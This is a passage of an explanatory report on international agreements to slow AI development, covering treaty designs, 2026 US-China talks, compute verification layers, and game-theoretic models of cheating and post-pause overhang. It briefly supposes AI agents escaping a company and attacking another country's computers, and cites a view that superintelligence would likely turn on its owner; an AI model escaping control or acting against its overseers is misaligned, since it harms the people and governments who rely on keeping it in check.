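The AI Futures Project considered a longer halt, which it calls Plan S, like the one Scher and colleagues want. Its main worry is that treaties break down. If this one broke down after a ten-year halt, the race would restart with alignment still unsolved, perhaps between countries on worse terms. A longer halt would also give a secret AI project more time to succeed. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial guide, quotes the project as saying that Plan S is better if the deal is stable and more capable AI would not help much with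 safety, and that Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and such AI would help. The project leans towards Plan A but says it is uncertain.

The two proposals also differ on research. Scher and colleagues would ban dangerous research, whereas Plan A would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms so that anyone could spot a dangerous method and ask governments to ban it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that publication could give the world an algorithm that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter preferred to limit such knowledge to vetted researchers and place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm and could each run it in secret. Restricting access keeps a dangerous discovery from other countries and criminals, but it does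 little to stop the two governments most able to use it.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

States must make a new decision each time they raise the ceiling, and for each new training method. In the Plan A scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the dispute reaches the two presidents. They bargain, make threats and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies in the United States. As a general rule, countries in the scenario ban practices that are "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)".

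*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A as half an agreement. Treaties normally narrow what the parties have to fight over. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't simply get its way. Plan A makes research visible and gives each side a way to punish the other, but it has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to punishment. The critic doubts that the gap is an accident, since a rule that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. There is also little reason to expect bargaining power to produce wise decisions about safety.

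One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author argued that even a deal that left governments to handle each case as it came would be a significant improvement on the present, because each side would at least know what the other was building. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing.

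The reply is convincing as a comparison with an unregulated race, but it does not answer the objection about signing. A government that signed would accept a definite new danger in return for protection from an uncertain one. Under Plan A, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its chips rather than lose them. The critic points out that a country whose economy depended less on chips could benefit from triggering this destruction. Evidence that an AI project has become dangerous may also be less clear than a missile launch detected by radar, because it may come from a panel of experts who disagree.

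A default rule would fill part of the gap. The ceiling could rise only when both governments agree, which would let either hold back progress, or it could rise on a schedule unless both agree to stop, which would let either block a safety measure. A government that fears loss of control should prefer the first rule, but its rival could then use the veto to extract concessions on trade or territory. Kokotajlo expects the countries to manage through constant contact between hundreds of officials, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Second World War. Those allies had a common enemy whose actions they could both see, whereas American and Chinese officials may disagree about whether the danger exists.

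The other dispute is about what each side gives up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions most likely to make the United States refuse. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would accept such intrusive inspections to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. It estimates the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and robots. Plan A's proposer accepted that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

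### One project instead of many

A joint project would avoid negotiations over who may do what. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. With no rivals, it could take as long as it needed. But the proposal does not cover the hardest parts, which are whether governments would accept it and what rules would enforce the ban on everyone else. Scher and colleagues have a more basic objection to continuing development under any management. They argue that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align superintelligence.

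The closest precedent is a 1946 plan to control atomic energy, which was never adopted. In June of that year Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and license and inspect the rest. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

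The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the weapons banned and destroyed first and international controls set up later. It also refused to give up its veto. At the end of 1946 the commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. The Americans would have kept their bombs while inspectors toured Soviet factories, and even after disarming they would have known how to build more. A joint AI project would face the same problem. China would have to open its laboratories to foreigners and close its own projects while American companies still had better models. If the Americans handed over their models first, they could not take them back. Plan A reduces the problem by letting China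 catch up over several years, but Friedman thinks Washington would reject that concession.

A more modest version leaves out the two leading countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries whose strong data protection and rule of law could give industries the confidence to adopt AI faster. It cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker, as precedents. The members might gain more influence over AI rules and depend less on foreign companies. But the project would not bind American or Chinese developers, and it could become another competitor to them, as Airbus is to Boeing. In most of the models of racing companies, another strong competitor makes the race faster.

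### What made earlier limits acceptable

Two treaties that did take effect suggest what was missing in 1946. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the production and use of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals found in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The first version would have halved both by the end of the century. Governments later agreed to a complete phase-out instead, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

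Several features made the limits easy to accept. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes were being developed, and DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so the more countries joined, the more the others lost by staying out. Such restrictions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to cooperate if enough others do.

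The Montreal Protocol also has a decision procedure that Plan A lacks. Members try to reach consensus on tightening an existing limit, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone. Countries could tolerate being outvoted because the worst result was higher prices for goods such as refrigerators.

Some of what helped countries limit CFCs also applies to AI. Few companies can make advanced chips, so the members of a treaty could deny them to outsiders, as Scher and colleagues propose. Less capable AI could also substitute for frontier AI in many uses. But no country thought that making more CFCs would let it dominate the others, and a factory that cheated did damage roughly in proportion to its output, whereas a single secret AI project could matter far more than its size suggests. The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to strongly oppose Plan A because they have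 the most power to lose. In 2026 some of their chief executives called for slower progress, as DuPont called for limits on CFCs, but unlike DuPont, their companies have no substitute product that would earn as much.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is a better match for rivalry between two powers. It limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The two arsenals were already similar in size, so neither side had to give up a lead. Each side also kept far more weapons than it needed to deter an attack, so a few hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance. The treaties fixed the numbers in advance, which left the parties few important decisions to argue about.

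An AI agreement would have none of these advantages at first. The United States is ahead, the gain from a small breach could grow if AI speeds up AI research, and a capability ceiling is much harder to define than a number of warheads. Plan A is designed to let other countries catch up, so parity might come with time, but the agreement would have to survive until then. Astral Codex Ten uses START to argue that no deal will last forever. Russia suspended New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An AI treaty that lasted as long as START and its successor would cover Plan A's whole timetable, but perhaps not the decades that Scher and colleagues' proposal may need.

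Kokotajlo points to two differences between AI and nuclear weapons that make restraint more attractive for AI. He thinks superintelligent AI built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on its owner, whereas a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to. Superintelligence could also help a president become a dictator, while nuclear weapons are of little use against political opponents at home. A government that accepts these arguments has a reason to limit its own AI whatever its rival does, which nuclear powers rarely had. If it rejects them, it will want to give up AI only after its rival does, much as the superpowers approached the bomb in 1946.

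### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has publicly offered to slow down. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September meeting, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular exchange that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement called the exchange the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

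If, for example, AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, officials could use an incident channel to explain that the attack was an accident before anyone retaliated. The channel does not limit how fast either country builds more capable agents. Regular talks could still make a limit more likely if they brought the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which is a condition for agreement in the moratorium game.

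Relations were less friendly before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the week before that he was frustrated by delays in restricting exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule, which took effect on the day the presidents met, requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

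Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The account does not mention limiting the pace of AI development. Keeping AI under human control could require a slower pace, but Xi did not say so publicly.

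EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump was more explicit, using the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to oppose global rules that could constrain AI. His opposition rules out Scher and colleagues' treaty and Plan A for now, but it leaves room for talks between the United States and China.

It is unclear whether they agreed on anything more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed a definition. The Chinese account contains no such agreement, and the White House had not released its own account when Head Topics described the meeting. Even if the claim is accurate, guardrails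 could mean anything from keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions to testing new models, and most of the possibilities would not affect the pace of development.

Chips remain the main obstacle. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes export controls as one of the big unresolved disputes and quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thinks the leaders may start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust. From Beijing's point of view, the United States is asking for cooperation on AI safety while trying to slow only China. In a Fox News interview described by Head Topics, Trump suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer ones have overtaken them. That would ease the dispute but still leave China with older chips than the United States.

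The governments would also need officials who could carry out an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the United States nor China has an institution that combines the technical ability to evaluate models, authority over national security, and access to the country's top leaders. The Americans and Soviets had years to develop specialist arms control staffs before they signed START. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, the Automated Coder could arrive as early as 2027, which would leave the United States and China little time to develop similar staffs.

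## Checking compliance and responding in time

The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I to New START, barred each side from interfering with the other's means of monitoring, such as satellites. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the photographs can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Governments that agree to limit AI therefore need other ways to check compliance.

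### What inspectors have to find out

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that a country uses its declared compute as it claims and has no large amount of undeclared compute. To check a declaration, they confirm which data and code produced a model, then test whether the model meets the rules. To rule out undeclared compute, they account for all the activity in known data centres and look for hidden ones. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so these checks would not cover smaller users.

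A treaty that also bans research, as Scher and colleagues' would, adds the task of checking that nobody is doing it.

Verification usually starts with compute because it is physical. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising areas for verification because frontier AI requires it. But small errors in tracking its use matter. If inspectors can't explain 1% of the activity in a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, the operator could be using 1,000 chips for something else, and in 23 days those chips could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit on training runs.

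However good their equipment, inspectors can verify that a training run stayed below a threshold but not that the threshold was low enough to keep people safe.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. Each could in principle work alone, and using several makes cheating harder.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness |
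|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records the chip keeps of its own work | Some features exist, but the full method needs research |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about violations | Could start soon |
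| Interviews | Staff members' answers and any inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | What agents, hackers and intercepted messages reveal | Already in use |

Features built into a chip offer the clearest view of what it has done, but both sides have to trust the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Adding new features might also require cooperation from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and chips with those features would take several years to become a meaningful share of the total.

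Network taps and sensors sit outside the chip, so inspectors could add them to existing data centres. A tap intercepts the data that chips exchange, and auditors compare it with what the operator declared. Sensors help auditors estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the declared work should have used 80 megawatt-hours and the sensors recorded 100, the operator would have to account for the other 20. Researchers still have to learn how to predict the energy use of declared work accurately enough for this comparison.

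Auditors would also rerun some of the declared work on chips they trust, to see whether it gives the declared results. They wouldn't have to rerun all of it, because if 1% of an operator's records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one.

Estimates of how long this would take vary. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install devices outside the chip in perhaps several months of focused work, but they rate rules on data centre computation as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. Astral Codex Ten puts the technology for Plan A one to two years away. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

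The shorter estimates seem to describe building the equipment, which is easier than making it withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could probably get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. An agreement that begins before then would at first have to rely on people and intelligence agencies.

Those layers work better when more people know about a violation. If each person on a secret project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 1,000 people but only 5% with 50. A government that chose a small, loyal team would be hard to catch this way, and having AI do more of the work would help it keep the team small.

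### Finding the chips

Inspectors can attach devices only to chips they know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to track chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, or the chips could report their location remotely. Visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

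Plan A starts by tracking advanced chips. So few companies design and make them that American and Chinese auditors could follow each new chip to a licensed customer. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way, according to Astral Codex Ten. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side could audit.

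The 98.5% figure is a forecast for a search that nobody has tried. Epoch AI already maps American data centres from satellite images and other evidence, but it warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant compute. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses the chips.

The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much AI compute China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments acted competently. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute and gives the median as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That much compute would reach Scher and colleagues' 10^24 limit in about 22 minutes.

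A hidden project of that size could therefore break a fixed limit on training almost at once. The AI Futures Project defends Plan A by arguing that the hidden project would still be far slower than the open projects, which would have most of the world's chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes the organization as giving such an effort less than a 10% chance of victory in its scenario. The commenter objects that China could benefit from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America. But the deal would also slow China's open projects, and China would risk losing the deal's benefits if the United States discovered the breach.

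Algorithms are a more serious weakness, because a hidden project could use the research that Plan A requires companies to publish. One of the plan's defenders replies that, for this reason, the scenario relies mainly on adding compute, which does not leak, and heavily limits algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project's staff had different intuitions about covert projects and say they remain substantially uncertain. They worry much more about a deal that begins once the Automated Coder exists than about the one in their scenario, which begins a year earlier.

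A government might instead try to train a model on many scattered, ordinary devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers this unrealistic. The largest successful decentralised training run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and personal computers. Harack and colleagues, however, deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make searching only the largest sites inadequate.

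### Checking a ban on research

A ban on research is harder to check because experiments can be tiny. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations in total. That is a tenth of the threshold at which Scher and colleagues' treaty would start to require approval for a training run. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

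Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more compute to find out which are useful. Inspectors could therefore review the code for every large training run on monitored chips and look for relevant methods that were unknown before the ban. A team that had secretly invented a better algorithm would risk discovery if it used it there, but could still use it in a secret data centre.

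This is one of 28 mechanisms that Scher lists, some of which he thinks may prove undesirable. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering seem the most effective ways to find secret projects, and governments know how to use both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

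Inspectors could also search suspicious sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power. At known AI companies, Scher favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI systems to do, with human inspectors seeing only the flagged cases.

Fairly few people would need to be watched. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many could advance frontier AI. He guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

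That advantage shrinks as AI learns to do research. A secret project now needs both experts and compute, and a missing expert may attract attention. Once AI can do the experts' work, the project needs only compute. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they monitor people, and with fewer legal and ethical objections, but only on chips they had found. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

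Monitoring people also creates risks. A government could use software on researchers' devices, or searches of their homes, to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents. A confidential whistleblower channel carries much less of this risk.

### Why detection is not enough

An American assessment of START distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Inspections are of little use to a government that discovers a breakout too late. The response window is the time it has to act before the violator's advantage becomes decisive.

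In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries that each decide whether to honour a pause or secretly advance. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Gan chose all these numbers for illustration.

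| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply and share control | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race and share control | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. Monitoring helps because a country that discovers a breakout in time can resume development, which leaves both with 1.0. The threat to resume is credible because the country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

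If *p* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating stops being attractive once *p* reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Gan assumes that inspectors discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance that they do so within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. Deterrence therefore requires

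*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than that, which gives

*m* ≤ 1.5/27, or about 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months. If it is shorter, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating is a greater burden than the agreement's benefits justify.

Deterrence in this sense is a modest goal, because at the minimum level of monitoring a country that cheats still succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% with a 12-month window, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that wanted to be nearly certain of stopping a breakout would need much cheaper monitoring.

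### How the response window shrinks

If the follower breaks out of a pause, the leader has until the follower catches up to respond, assuming the leader can restart instantly. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the breakout comes at the start of the pause. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

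| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of complying after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In this example, catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which a voluntary agreement can't hold. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but complying would be worth less than the 1.0 each country gets from racing, so neither would pay for the inspections.

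A fixed standard for inspections would fail for the same reason. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breach are fast enough at the start of the pause, but by month 12 they would find it more than a month after the follower had caught up.

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and the agreement lasts until month 31.8. About four months of the planned 36-month pause then remain, which is too little time for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts anyway. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting.

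A slower response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart development, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. A government could keep staff and equipment ready to shorten this delay, but the same preparations would also make it easier for that government to break out of the agreement.

The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk under cooperation by about a third, from 10% to 6.8% in the game. Complying would then be worth about 2.6 instead of 2.5, which would make cheating less tempting and give both countries reason to spend more on monitoring. They would need a window of only 5.44 months, so the agreement could last until month 25.5. The benefit would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring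 by more than 27%.

### What the date depends on

The direction of Gan's result is more reliable than its specific date. More compute shortens the time a rival needs, but whether the agreement fails at month 18.9 depends on who the rivals are, how they see the danger, and how much compute a cheater can use.

In Gan's model, the follower depends heavily on copying the leader. If only 41% of its initial progress came from copying and it was still six months behind, it would catch up sooner, and the agreement would last only until month 2.5. Between two equally capable countries, any secret progress puts the cheating country ahead, so how long the agreement lasts depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead requires as much progress as a country would make in the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if the first six months' progress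 is enough, the agreement can never start.

Greater fear of a race doesn't always make an agreement easier to enforce. The risk from a race is 40% in the game but 80% in Gan's simulation of the same rivalry. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then last until month 10.4. If the danger of a full-speed takeoff is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

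Gan's model probably overstates the speed of a secret breakout under a deal like Plan A. It lets the follower secretly use its whole research programme and all its growing compute, which chip tracking is meant to prevent. Suppose the follower owns a tenth of the world's AI compute and hides 1.4% of the world total, the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The secret project then has 14% of the follower's usual compute, so its own research runs at about 37% of the usual speed under Gan's square-root rule. With a six-month lead, the simple catch-up formula gives about 18 months instead of 12, even if the project copies the leader's work as fast as before. If inspectors also controlled all new chips, the hidden stock wouldn't grow, and the window would shrink much more slowly.

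A country could instead seize its monitored data centres and use all its chips, but its rival would find out almost immediately. Chip tracking may therefore be most useful for forcing a country that cheats to either progress slowly or cheat openly. This matters for Plan A because its final pause is meant to last about five years, far beyond month 18.9.

Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. A strange power reading could mean a secret training run or a faulty meter, and a government that restarted development over a faulty meter would end the pause for nothing. The game also leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which could make cooperation easier because each side would have more to lose by cheating. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even with good monitoring, so inspections can make an agreement possible without guaranteeing that governments will keep it.

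### Inspections that threaten security

The monitoring cost in Gan's model covers only resources. As Gan notes, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten security. An inspector who counts chips also learns where an attack would do the most damage, and one who reads training code could bring a valuable algorithm back to the rival. By this reasoning, an agreement needs a level of inspection that reassures the rival without giving it a dangerous advantage, and sometimes no such level may exist.

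In Gan's example, the countries can agree at the start of the pause only if monitoring costs no more than 47*m*, and the resources for monitoring already cost 27*m*. If inspections also exposed secrets worth more than 20*m* to either country, that country would refuse the inspections and the agreement would fail, even though both countries would prefer a pause to a race.

Privacy-preserving verification aims to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the data behind it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire that carries information between a group of chips and the outside world. The taps compute a hash of the data, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Inspectors can't practically reconstruct the data from the hash, but if the operator later changes the data, its hash will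 no longer match the one the tap computed.

An auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. There, a program that both sides have examined would check whether the work followed the rules, without either side seeing the other's data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system that runs the checks on computers cut off from outside networks and doesn't require the two sides to trust the same chips.

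If these methods work, they could protect models, data and code, which are among the secrets companies and governments most want to keep. The methods still have to be shown to withstand expert attackers. The neutral data centre would be an obvious target for spies, since both sides would send it their most sensitive data. Some equipment could let inspectors switch chips off as well as monitor them, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

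Hashes do not hide a data centre's location. Harack and colleagues recommend building AI facilities away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors have less to see. They also want research into monitored data centres in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed places. They expect the use of AI in weapons to remain very hard to verify even after five years of work.

Privacy-preserving methods also work only where inspectors have installed them. To find a hidden data centre, a government still needs spies, informants or the right to search a rival's territory, and these are the methods most likely to expose other secrets.

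## What happens when a slowdown ends

Even a slowdown that nobody cheats on will probably end, whether because a treaty expires, a new government withdraws or researchers decide it is safe to continue. What happens next depends partly on the overhang, the compute or know-how that builds up during a slowdown and makes progress faster once the limits end. If factories keep making chips while capability stands still, developers restart with far more compute than they had when they stopped.

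This objection became prominent in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics replied that chips and training methods would keep improving during the pause, so developers would soon make up much of the lost time. The companies didn't pause, so nobody could test the prediction. Some slowdowns proposed since then would last for years, which makes the objection more serious.

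### How fast progress would be after a pause

Suppose that every company stops at the Automated Coder for *d* months and then goes back to putting half of its compute into capability research. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every twelve. The takeoff period requires the same total amount of research whenever it happens. If it would have lasted 18 months without a pause, its length after the pause, *T*, follows from

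2^(*T*/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1)/2^(*d*/12)

For a one-year pause, the bracket is 1.828 and the divisor is 2, so the right-hand side is 1.914, or 2 to the power of 0.937. *T* is therefore 12 × 0.937, or 11.2 months.

Gan uses this formula for a secret project that begins partway through a pause. The table applies it to an open restart, which is a new calculation rather than one of his results. The last column uses his rate of safety learning.

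| Pause | Compute at restart | Takeoff period after restart | Later hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | 1 |
| 1 year | 4× | 11.2 months | 0.36 |
| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months | 0.13 |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 1.0 month | 0.006 |

The takeoff column depends mainly on how fast compute grows. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but he calls this a fast case. If compute doubled only once a year during the pause, takeoff would last 14.4 months after a one-year pause and 4.8 months after a five-year pause. One month is probably too short regardless, because the formula sets no minimum time for a training run or an experiment.

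The formula also assumes that methods don't improve during the pause, so it overestimates the length of the takeoff period. If each year engineers halved the compute needed for a given result, the takeoff period after a one-year pause would be 8.6 months instead of 11.2. Companies could also stockpile training data, as the AI Futures Project warns.

The hazard column rests on separate assumptions: each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard, everything researchers learn from weaker AI still applies to stronger AI, and they never run out of useful things to learn. Gan fitted the 8.3% to the AI Futures Project's guess about a risk cap. At that rate, five years of research would make later AI about 175 times less dangerous, which is a lot to expect from studying a single generation of systems.

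The overhang also undoes part of the benefit, because a shorter takeoff gives researchers less time to learn while capability is rising. A one-year pause delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months, so researchers gain only that much extra time. The final system is therefore 0.64 times as dangerous as it would have been without the pause, rather than the 0.36 times it would be if researchers had gained the full year.

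The next table is also a new calculation from Gan's formulas. It shows how dangerous the final system would be per month of use, on a scale where 1 is the danger with no pause.

| During the pause | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual safety learning, compute keeps growing | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Half the usual learning, compute keeps growing | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| No safety learning, compute keeps growing | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
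| Usual safety learning, compute stands still | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.006 |

If safety learning stalls during a pause, the final system becomes more dangerous the longer the pause lasts. Gan assumes that safety learning runs at half its usual rate when companies use all their compute to serve customers, so a one-year halt of that kind would leave the final system slightly more dangerous than no halt. The total risk could still fall, because with a faster takeoff each dangerous system would be in use for fewer months.

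If governments also cap chip production so that compute stops growing, the takeoff period still lasts 18 months after the restart, and the extra research keeps its full benefit. A cap would also keep the response window from shrinking during the pause.

In Gan's model, speed does harm only by reducing the time for safety research. The model leaves out the time institutions need to respond, which is a serious omission when the takeoff period lasts a month. METR's tests of a single model could take half of that month, and few governments could respond to the results in the time left. After a pause, researchers could therefore be much better prepared, but institutions could still have almost no time to use the researchers' findings.

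### Restarting under rules

Companies don't have to put all the compute they accumulate during a pause into research. Gan points out that after a one-year pause, a company has four times as much compute, so it can do research at its original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half. A rule that limited companies to using an eighth of their compute for research would make the takeoff period last 18 months again. It would also free three eighths of their compute for customers or safety research.

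If the agreement collapses, nobody enforces that rule. Suppose companies race after a one-year pause and put 95% of their compute into capability research, leaving Gan's usual 5% for safety. By his formulas, the takeoff period would then last 8.8 months. If the rules outlast the pause, it could last 18 months with the same stock of chips.

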